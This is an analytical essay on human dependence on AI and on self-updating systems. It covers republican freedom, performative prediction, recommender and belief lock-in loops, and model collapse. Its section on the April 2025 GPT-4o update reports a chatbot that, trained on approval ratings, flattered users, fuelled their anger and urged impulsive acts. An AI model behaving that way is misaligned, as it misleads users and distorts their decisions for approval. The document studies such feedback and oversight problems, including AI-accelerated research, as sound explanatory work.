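In the republican tradition of political thought, people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with slaves whose master may treat them as he pleases but mostly leaves them alone. Republicans find it absurd that defining freedom as the absence of interference would give these slaves a good deal of it, when the master could begin whipping them tomorrow. An older entry in the encyclopedia applies the same reasoning to Britain's American colonists, who remained subjects however kindly Britain governed them.

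On one view, people lose their freedom when someone gains the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. A company that ran everyone's advisers, and could change their aims or withdraw them without asking, would have this power over its users, however contented they were. A happy person might never feel this loss, and the argument does not depend on a theory of well-being.

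But republicans object to domination, and dependence does not always involve domination. A village that would die without its river is not dominated by it, because a river has no will. People could depend on AI for almost everything and remain free in the republican sense if they jointly controlled the systems, could challenge the systems' decisions and could replace the companies that ran them. Tocqueville would still have objected if citizens had stopped exercising their own will in daily life, a loss that gets little attention in the republican account.

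### Recipients instead of agents

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, distinguishes moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent understands moral reasons, acts on them and takes responsibility. A moral patient is a being to whom good or bad things can happen, such as a baby or a dog. Adults are both. Danaher thinks robots would lead people to use their agency less and become mostly recipients of benefits, though he does not claim that anyone would lose their status as an agent.

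Losing one outlet for agency need not matter, since people who no longer drive can put their energy into something else. Danaher therefore considers which other outlets would remain. Automation may end most paid work, through which people support their families and serve others. They might then turn to politics, but officials increasingly rely on algorithms they cannot understand or challenge. When an official stops someone's benefits because a program suspects fraud, Danaher says the official is little more than a "rubber stamp". That leaves private life, where digital assistants already find partners for people and prompt them to exercise. A guaranteed income would pay the bills, but Danaher thinks it would also make people more passive, like patients.

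He thinks this threatens more than individual happiness. Liberal states justify rights to liberty partly by pointing to people's capacity to direct their own lives. If people hardly used that capacity, the rights might come to seem less important.

The argument depends on people losing all three outlets at once. People who lose their jobs but govern their town, or who leave government to officials but raise children and write music, are still agents. The American guaranteed-income experiment also does not suggest that receiving an income makes people passive. Danaher acknowledges that people can shape the technology, but doubts it will be easy when profit, efficiency and convenience all favour more automation.

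### The capacity to care

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) interprets what Russell calls enfeeblement differently. He thinks the greater danger is that people would stop caring about anything very much, rather than that they would lose know-how. By caring he means involvement with people and projects that matter to someone, not affection, and he points out that members of drug cartels can care in this sense as much as doctors do.

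Rousse describes caring as a set of skills that people have to practise:

- *Receptivity* is being open to something that unexpectedly seems important, as when people fall in love. A system that arranges every option in advance leaves fewer openings for it.
- *Linguistic articulation* is turning a vague unease into words. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise a common wrong and organise against it.
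- *Commitment under uncertainty* is devoting oneself to a person or project without a guarantee. Someone who always takes the option a system rates best gets little practice at this.
- *Conscientious coordination* is making requests and promises, keeping them and repairing the damage after a failure. AI agents that arrange everything among themselves could take over this work.

Suppose a teacher feels that something is wrong at her school but can't say what. A chatbot could write an eloquent letter of complaint, and she might sign it without finding out what she thinks. Or it could ask what happened and when she first felt uneasy, and leave the writing to her. Rousse calls the first approach "catering" and wants designers to aim for the second, which supports the teacher's own caring.

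Rousse's account best explains how someone could be comfortable and still have lost a great deal, since a person who cares about nothing may be calm and free from pain. But Rousse gives reasons to expect these skills to decline, not measurements showing that they do. Delegation could also leave people more time for what they care about. A father who no longer has to fill in school forms may spend the evening with his daughter. The passivity of Marienthal's unemployed men fits Rousse's account, but they had also lost their wages, which could also explain it.

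### Delegation as a choice

Defenders of the comfortable society can reply that delegating can itself be a decision. A novelist who lets a system manage her money and meals so that she can write is still carrying out her plan of life. Someone could also decide, after thinking carefully, that a life with very few decisions suits him. People who enter a monastery and promise to obey an abbot make this kind of choice, and few would say they have no will of their own.

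Most people seem to want a more limited form of delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 Americans about everyday tasks and work. They were often willing to let AI do large parts of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. These are stated preferences, and the earlier experiments suggest that people who intend to supervise a system may accept whatever it produces.

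*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) argues that people who leave work voluntarily may fare much better than those forced out, even in the same material circumstances. People who choose to leave may also be healthier or have clearer plans, so choice may not explain the whole difference. Still, a society in which people gave up decisions willingly might be much happier than one in which the same decisions were taken from them.

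A free choice to delegate does not guarantee that the delegate will act for the person's good. Standard welfare economics assumes that the person choosing is the person whose welfare is at stake, so market choices reveal something about what makes people better off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that delegation breaks this link. If an AI agent picks someone's holidays, the bookings show what the agent selected, and economists need separate evidence of whether the traveller is better off.

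It also matters whether people can change their minds. One of Alexander's readers proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gave advice without a reason the reader could understand. This use is plainly autonomous. A wearer in the last stage also chose freely at the beginning, but can no longer review that choice. Mill thought people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that justified respecting their choice. A society that could not take decisions back from algorithms would be in a similar position, and its children would never have made the original choice.

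### Who is to say that contented people are worse off?

Telling happy people that their lives lack something seems close to paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good against their wishes. Well-educated people have often looked down on other people's pleasures, and philosophers may overrate thinking because they do it for a living. A woman whose disability makes every errand exhausting might also be insulted to hear that struggle is good for her character.

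But one can judge that a life could be better without forcing anyone to change it. Mill valued individuality highly and was also a leading opponent of paternalism. In *On Liberty*, he objected to restrictions on the sale of poisons because they infringe the buyer's liberty, though he accepted labels that warned of the danger. By that standard, a government could require AI companies to tell users which skills they might lose, but could not ban adults from using an adviser on the ground that it would make them lazy. The earring's first piece of advice is a similar warning, but an inadequate one because it does not mention its effect on the brain.

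Designers cannot avoid the problem as easily. Rousse, following the writer Brian Christian, says that a good carer sometimes goes against what people want now to help them towards what they "want to want". A tutor who withholds an answer does this, and the student may be grateful. An AI system that refused to book a table because its user ought to practise making phone calls would be annoying, and if everyone depended on it, it would have the kind of power that republicans fear. Letting users choose in advance when a system should hold back would reduce the paternalism. But a thoroughly passive person would not bother to choose, so a company or a government would have to set the default.

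### Utopias where nobody is needed

Danaher later gave a more hopeful picture in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that society should hasten the end of most paid work because work is bad for most people most of the time. He writes that human obsolescence is imminent, but he told Luke Robert Mason in the interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* that he meant people's activities would become less significant, not that people would die out. Danaher still lists the slide into moral patiency among five threats from automation, along with lost achievement, a less understandable world, constant distraction, and manipulation.

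Danaher considers two responses to these threats. People could merge with machines to remain useful, but he thinks this "cyborg utopia" carries serious risks and is less attractive than it first appears. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to activities with no practical importance. Some would take place in computer simulations, but Danaher argues that much of ordinary life is already virtual. A chess tournament, for example, follows invented rules and produces nothing that anybody needs. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of Danaher's book, he thinks such a world could allow "the highest expressions of human agency, virtue, and talent".

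Playing games is very different from floating in Nozick's tank, because the players really choose their moves and know that they are playing. Games are also unusually ill-suited to delegation. Another of Alexander's readers observed that letting a computer pick one's chess moves would be boring, cheating or both. Professional Go players still play their own matches.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort serves no practical purpose. In a review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the end of paid work as only "shallow redundancy". People could cope with that by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation. In "deep redundancy" even self-improvement loses its point, because tiny robots keep people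 fit while they sleep and machines write new skills directly into their brains.

Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People might feel pleasures far beyond any known today, and AI could give them what he calls "artificial purpose" by designing challenges for them. The Independent notes that climbing Everest is already like this, since nobody needs to do it. Some actions would also keep their point because of who performs them. For example, a machine could not replace the scarf a man knitted for his sister, even if it could knit a better one. Alexander jokes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that engineers could make life feel so meaningful that people would beg them to stop.

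Feeling that life is meaningful may not be enough. Bostrom takes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz a theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a world of deep redundancy could not do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that should not be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it properly against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

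Both utopias offer the most to people who want something worth doing but find that machines do it better. A chess club or a handmade scarf is little help to someone who has stopped wanting to do anything. An AI system could tempt that person with a challenge designed to be irresistible, and they might enjoy it and even benefit from it. But the system would then be choosing what the person wanted as well as how to get it, which goes further than the earring does.

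## How do systems that update themselves shape social life?

A system can influence what people want and believe even if they still make all their own decisions. A music service that suggests jazz leaves listeners free to play something else, but some will come to like jazz, and the service will learn from what they play. Each later version depends partly on behaviour that an earlier version encouraged. The service is therefore self-updating, although its engineers still decide when to retrain it and on what data.

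Self-updating systems fall into three broad kinds:

- *Recommenders* learn from clicks and viewing times, which depend on what earlier versions showed people.
- *Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text and from people's ratings of their answers. Earlier models wrote some of that text and may have influenced the people who wrote the rest or gave the ratings.
- *AI that helps to build its successors* writes code and runs experiments at the companies that develop it. This process could continue with very little input from the public.

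### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when acting on it changes the outcome. Traffic forecasts are performative because they send drivers to other roads, and recommendations because they shape tastes.

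An invented example shows what happens when engineers keep retraining such a system. A video app predicts how many minutes a day its average user will watch, and lines up that many minutes of videos. Users watch for 10 minutes plus half of the app's latest prediction. The app first predicts zero, so people watch for 10 minutes. After retraining, it predicts 10, and people watch for 15. It then predicts 15, and they watch for 17.5, then 18.75, and so on towards 20, with each round halving the remaining gap. At 20, the prediction is correct because people watch for 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so retraining no longer changes it.

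The prediction settles because people's viewing moves by only half as much as the prediction does. Other reactions lead to other results:

| Minutes that users watch | Predictions after each retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 plus half the prediction | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 10 minus half the prediction | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| 10 minus the prediction | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |
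| 10 plus 1.2 times the prediction | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Keeps growing |

The alternating case resembles a traffic app that reports a clear road, fills it with drivers, then reports a busy road and empties it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges on a single stable prediction if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that people's behaviour can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise. A larger γ means the loss curves more steeply around its lowest point, which pulls the model more firmly towards the best answer. β is a limit on how abruptly that pull can change when the model or the data change. For squared errors, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the video app ε is 0.5, so the prediction settles.

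If the condition fails, or if the loss is not smooth and curved enough for γ and β to exist, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, adds that even when retraining converges, it only approaches the stable point, so in practice engineers stop when the updates become very small.

A stable prediction can still be bad for people. Users of the video app would watch for only 10 minutes if it made no predictions, and many might prefer that. But its engineers see a forecast with no error, and they can't tell from their latest data that the forecast caused half of the viewing.

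A stable prediction is also not always the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a music service with two groups of listeners. Without the service's influence, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would play a certain song. Each prediction moves the real figure further from 50 per cent, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50. Retraining settles on predictions of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, both exactly right. Yet the service would have a slightly lower average squared error for individual listeners if it predicted 66.7 and 33.3 per cent. These predictions are exaggerated, but they would push the real figures to 63.3 and 36.7 per cent. Individuals would then be easier to predict because each group would be less evenly divided. The most accurate system may therefore be one that makes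 people more predictable, which is not obviously good for them.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable prediction is far less accurate than the best one, and describes a case in which retraining converges on the worst possible prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a large class of losses, the stable and best predictions are close when people react only weakly to them. The problem is therefore most serious for systems that strongly influence behaviour.

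This theory assumes that people always react to a given model in the same way. But a listener who has used a recommender for five years may have different tastes from a newcomer, and so react differently to the same suggestion. The theory explains how predictions stabilize but leaves out lasting changes in people, which matter most in the long run.

### What recommenders learn from clicks

Companies want to know what their users value, but they can mostly measure only what users do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that quick reactions such as anger and envy are easier to predict than considered judgements, because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A recommender trained on clicks will therefore mainly learn what provokes quick reactions. It then shows users more of what provokes them and collects more of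 the same reactions as training data.

Lerman also describes MusicLab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them into groups that could see only their own group's download counts. When the site listed songs by popularity, a few songs received most of the downloads, and different songs became hits in different groups. The researchers measured a song's quality by its success among people who saw no counts, and this measure poorly predicted its success elsewhere.

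MusicLab used a simple count of downloads, which shows that a feedback loop can turn small accidents into large differences without sophisticated AI. People in one group would have had no way to know that their favourite song owed its success partly to luck. Taste still mattered, though, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

Effects on real platforms are harder to establish. Lerman attributes political hostility and poor mental health partly to these loops, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental illness. They also haven't settled how far recommenders create echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that found such effects, other studies that did not, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion.

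### The chatbot update that flattered its users

Chatbots can learn from approval much as recommenders learn from clicks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

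OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. During training, a model's answers are scored using several signals, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

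Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't check for flattery, and the company trusted the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the update was a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

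Approval can therefore train a chatbot to behave in ways its developer did not intend. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users gave unusually good ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or take over their personal decisions. The GPT-4o case shows only half of a feedback loop. Users' ratings changed the model, but nobody showed that the model changed users' opinions in a way that affected their later ratings.

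People also corrected the problem within days, which is evidence that such systems do not inevitably run out of control. The problem may have been easier to notice because the change was sudden. If a chatbot became slightly more flattering each year, users might gradually change their idea of a normal answer, and comparing each version only with the previous one might show little difference.

### How a chatbot and its users could settle on a falsehood

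Qiu and colleagues propose a mathematical model of how an AI system and its users could settle permanently on a false belief. In the model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the average yearly rainfall in a valley. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements.

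People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already includes what they told the AI. They count their own evidence twice and become too confident. They then report this stronger belief to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else, and they all count it again.

With *N* − 1 users and one AI, beliefs settle on a falsehood when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means treating it as having only a tenth of its stated precision.

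The product of the number of users and the trust in each direction measures how much of the users' confidence returns to them after a trip through the AI. With 100 users and trust of 0.11 in both directions, it is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so old evidence gains 21 per cent in weight on every trip. New measurements get no extra weight to offset this. In the long run, an initial measurement counts about 45 times as much as an equally good one taken twenty trips later. Early errors therefore never average out, even though everyone grows more certain. If trust is 0.09 in both directions, the product is 0.81, so old evidence fades a little on each trip and beliefs approach the truth.

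Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold by running 15 simulations at each of several values of the product. Beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a wrong value every time when it was 1.1.

With 100 users, crossing the threshold takes trust of only slightly more than 0.1 in each direction, and with more users it takes even less. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves, as people who already depended on it might.

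This model also treats any value that is not exactly right as a "false" belief. People's random errors partly cancel out, so a large group might lock in a rainfall estimate that is off by only a millimetre. The result is more troubling if everyone starts with the same error, perhaps from using the same faulty type of rain gauge, because those errors would not cancel out.

People in the model never talk to each other, and they never realise that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge that AI acquires without human help could counteract lock-in, but they do not know how strong these effects are compared with the feedback loop.

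### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The same model also played a supposed expert, who knew only what the 100 people believed and repeatedly sent them a summary of those beliefs.

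On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the range. On Ginsburg, the simulated people started in two opposing camps but held almost the same view after 200 rounds. Simple averaging would have left them near the middle. But the researchers told them how much to trust the expert, gave them no new evidence, and ran them all on the same language model, so real people would probably disagree for longer.

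The researchers looked for signs of the same process among real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. They removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated. They then used AI to extract more than five million concepts from the rest and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They counted messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them were usually on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

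The diversity of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people learn to use a chatbot for more purposes, but they could not fully explain why the results differed between the models.

A gradual fall could have many causes, so the researchers also examined the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions learned from more recent human data that earlier versions had influenced, diversity should fall faster after each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three switches they could study. Other measures gave unclear results for one switch, and on one measure diversity appeared to rise, though this could have been chance.

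Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops happened. An update can change what a model is good at, and therefore what people use it for, without changing anyone's opinions.

The measure also records what people mention rather than what they believe. A thousand people who argue about abortion would seem less diverse than a thousand people who ask about different religions and agree on everything. The WildChat results are consistent with a feedback loop, but they are not direct evidence that people's beliefs are converging, let alone that they have converged on something false.

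### Feedback that drives models apart

The lock-in model assumes that everyone uses the same AI. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine et al., 2026) considers what might happen if people with different politics choose different models. Each model would learn from its own users, move closer to their views and attract more people like them. Society would then become more divided instead of more uniform.

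An earlier experiment provides some evidence for the first step. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Politics predicted people's choices even when they earned money for accurate answers, and 71 per cent returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback generated from real American survey responses. In each pair, one model's simulated audience was 90 per cent Democratic and the other's was 90 per cent Republican. They then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. The two gave different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of the questions on average, depending on the type of model. In every run, the differences overall matched the audiences' politics.

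Some of these differences must be due to chance, but the researchers did not measure how many by comparing models trained separately on the same audience. They also deliberately made the audiences much more one-sided than those of real chatbots. When they trained two of the models less intensively, the pairs disagreed on only 3 to 4 per cent of the questions. A company that gives little weight to user feedback might therefore see hardly any political drift.

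In another test, on a very small model, the researchers replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two models disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

They ran each version only once, so the exact figures may not mean much, but disagreement fell at every step.

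Nobody has yet shown the third step, in which people notice the new differences and sort themselves further. Törnberg and colleagues studied it only in a computer simulation. Price, quality or convenience may matter more to most people than a chatbot's politics, and companies can balance the feedback they use.

These results are compatible with the lock-in hypothesis because the outcome depends on who shares a model. People who share one might grow more alike, while groups with separate models might grow apart and each become locked into its own beliefs. Pooling feedback works against division, but it also brings the situation closer to the one Qiu and colleagues worry about, in which people share a single AI.

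A company could instead let one model give different answers to different people, since, as OpenAI observed after withdrawing its update, a single default cannot suit everyone. But when Törnberg and colleagues trained the model Mistral on balanced feedback that identified each user's party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the test questions. Another model did so for only 3 to 4 per cent. People with different politics could therefore get different accounts of the world from the same chatbot. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, because in their model even a single user and an AI can lock in a false belief.

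### Machine culture and model collapse

In the study of cultural evolution, culture includes everything people learn from one another, from recipes to moral rules. People invent new variants, pass some on and drop others. In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for culture in which machines take part in all three processes.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems already shape social life. Image generators produce new designs, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommenders affect which works people encounter. People also select among machine behaviours, because their ratings help determine how the next chatbot will behave. This selection went wrong in the GPT-4o update.

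People can also learn something valuable from machines and keep it. Some Go professionals, for example, improved after programs overtook them, and AlphaGo's highly unconventional 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol showed how much there was to learn. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested whether people would retain a machine's discovery once the machine was gone. The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, the first generation included three machines. Later generations were entirely human and could learn from earlier ones. The machines had a lasting effect when they found strategies that people rarely discovered but could easily learn and teach.

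In those cases, people gained a new ability that no longer required a machine. But the study also points out that machines might discover strategies too difficult for people to learn or preserve. Anyone who wanted the benefits of those strategies would have to keep relying on the machine.

Machines may also influence culture through language, though less visibly. Language has always changed without anyone planning it, as millions of speakers make small choices about words. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that AI-generated text now contributes to this change. When a word becomes popular, researchers need a way to separate the influence of chatbots from other reasons people may have adopted it.

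*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that AI's participation in culture makes culture harder to predict. Researchers use language models to measure a culture, while people use the same technology to produce more of it. The paper argues that as these tools describe a culture's present state more precisely, they become worse at forecasting its future. It compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum. But influence does not always make prediction harder. In the video app, repeated retraining led to a perfect forecast because the forecast had helped to produce the behaviour.

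A related problem, called model collapse, affects the AI models themselves. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on text from earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first. If an expression occurs in one text in 10,000, it will appear on average twice in a model's 20,000 training texts, but there is a 14 per cent chance that it will not appear at all. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on the first one's output will probably never learn the expression, and every later generation can lose others in the same way.

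Model collapse is avoidable. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when researchers kept the original human data and added the machine-made text to it. Companies also have a strong reason to prevent collapse, because customers will not pay for a model that keeps getting worse. They have less reason to prevent a milder loss, in which a model still works well but rarely produces minority dialects or unusual opinions. They also have no commercial reason to prevent lock-in if their customers like hearing their own beliefs repeated.

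### AI that helps to build its successors

AI companies now use their own models for much of the development of new ones. At Anthropic, contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

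METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI has sped up the company's progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, the pace without the extra help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

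These figures are uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access to their models.

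METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

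METR studied the speed of research inside one company, so any effect on social life has to be inferred. The simplest inference is that people would have less time to adapt. If a new generation of models arrived every six months instead of every year, a school that took two years to redesign its exams would have to cope with four generations instead of two. People would also have less time to learn each model's typical mistakes before the next one replaced it.

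But better models change society only once people use them. A hospital may keep the same approved system for years, even if its supplier develops new ones quickly. METR's estimate also concerns well-defined tasks, and progress may be slower in the less well-defined work of advising people or governing institutions.

Faster AI research might reduce the risk of lock-in. An AI that learned more from experiments and less from its users' opinions would have a lower λ₁, so it would repeat fewer of their mistakes back to them. But the public would also have less influence on what AI became. OpenAI already trains its models partly on example answers that other models wrote. If AI also took over most of the checking, a bias could pass from one generation of models to the next without any user rewarding it, and user complaints might do less to remove it than they did in April 2025.

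## How do dependence and self-updating systems compare as concerns?

Dependence and the influence of self-updating systems can each occur without the other. An accountant may be unable to work without a program that does not learn from her. A music service that learns from a listener may gradually change his taste even though he still makes every choice himself. In this section, a "fixed" system is one that does not learn from its users, though its makers may still revise it for other reasons, such as a change in the law.

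| | Dependence | Self-updating systems |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | People's skills and habits, and how many experts remain | The system, and through it people's tastes, beliefs and norms |
| Must the system make mistakes? | No, because a reliable system gives people less reason to practise | No, because a system can predict correctly what it has itself caused |
| Speed | Usually years, although effort can drop within minutes | Updates take hours to months, but norms probably take years to shift |
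| Who could notice | Anyone who takes the system away and tests people | Mainly someone who can compare old and new versions, or users and non-users |
| How reversible | People can retrain, slowly, while someone can still teach them | A company can restore an old version in a day, but not people's old opinions |
| Evidence | Case studies and short experiments, with little on lasting loss in adults | Separate evidence for each half of the loop, but the whole loop mainly in models and simulations |
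| What would help | Practice without the system, and staff who can take over | Learning from checkable results, and keeping old versions for comparison |

### Who would notice

People often can't tell a good adviser from a bad one unless they learn the right answer some other way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

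People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust a chatbot. They went along with it 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right, and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. Among people who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so they had learned nothing useful about the chatbot from experience.

An employer can discover lost skills by switching a system off for a day. The same test would not reveal a drift in taste or opinion, because people keep their new tastes and opinions when the system is off. Some users notice when a chatbot tries too hard to please them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who responded by using ChatGPT only for practical tasks, but such accounts can't show how common this is.

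### Four combinations

People can become dependent on a system that doesn't update itself. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that in 2008 adopted a program to track clients' buildings, machinery and other fixed assets. The program calculated how much value the assets lost each year for accounting and tax purposes. It worked so well that queries from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. The accountants were legally responsible for the program's reports but no longer checked them, and they rarely looked at the explanations it provided for its calculations.

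In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do this work, not realising how much their staff relied on the old one. The accountant who kept the firm's knowledge up to date left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not match. The old program had automatically made an adjustment that some of the accountants did not know was necessary. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to correct the accounts.

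Dependence on the program had made the firm fragile, even though the program had not failed. The firm avoided stagnation only because the maker revised the program each year as tax rules changed. If the maker had stopped, the program would have kept applying old rules, and the accountants probably could not have told that its reports were out of date. A society that had lost all its experts would have nobody to make such revisions.

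**Active people, fixed system.** The same firm later moved towards this combination. Its accountants studied the law, attended compulsory training and worked through cases by hand, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again while keeping the knowledge within its teams. This is the least worrying combination, although it takes staff time that a competitor might not spend. The study relies on interviews rather than tests of skill, and the first interviews took place after the program was gone. However, it is unusual in following one organisation through reliance, loss and recovery.

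**Active people, updating system.** People can keep all their skills and still change their idea of what is normal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people received advice about a personal conflict. Those who used a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a non-flattering one. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to return.

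All of these people could still apologise. But if a company trained its next chatbot on their ratings, the new version might take the user's side even more often. Over several versions, people who still made all their own decisions could come to expect fewer apologies from themselves and others. The experiments measured only the first step, since nobody retrained the chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots already influence active people's language. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites studies that found words typical of chatbots spreading in academic papers and podcasts. A fixed chatbot could also spread its typical words, but an updating one may then learn from the changed language as if it were ordinary human usage.

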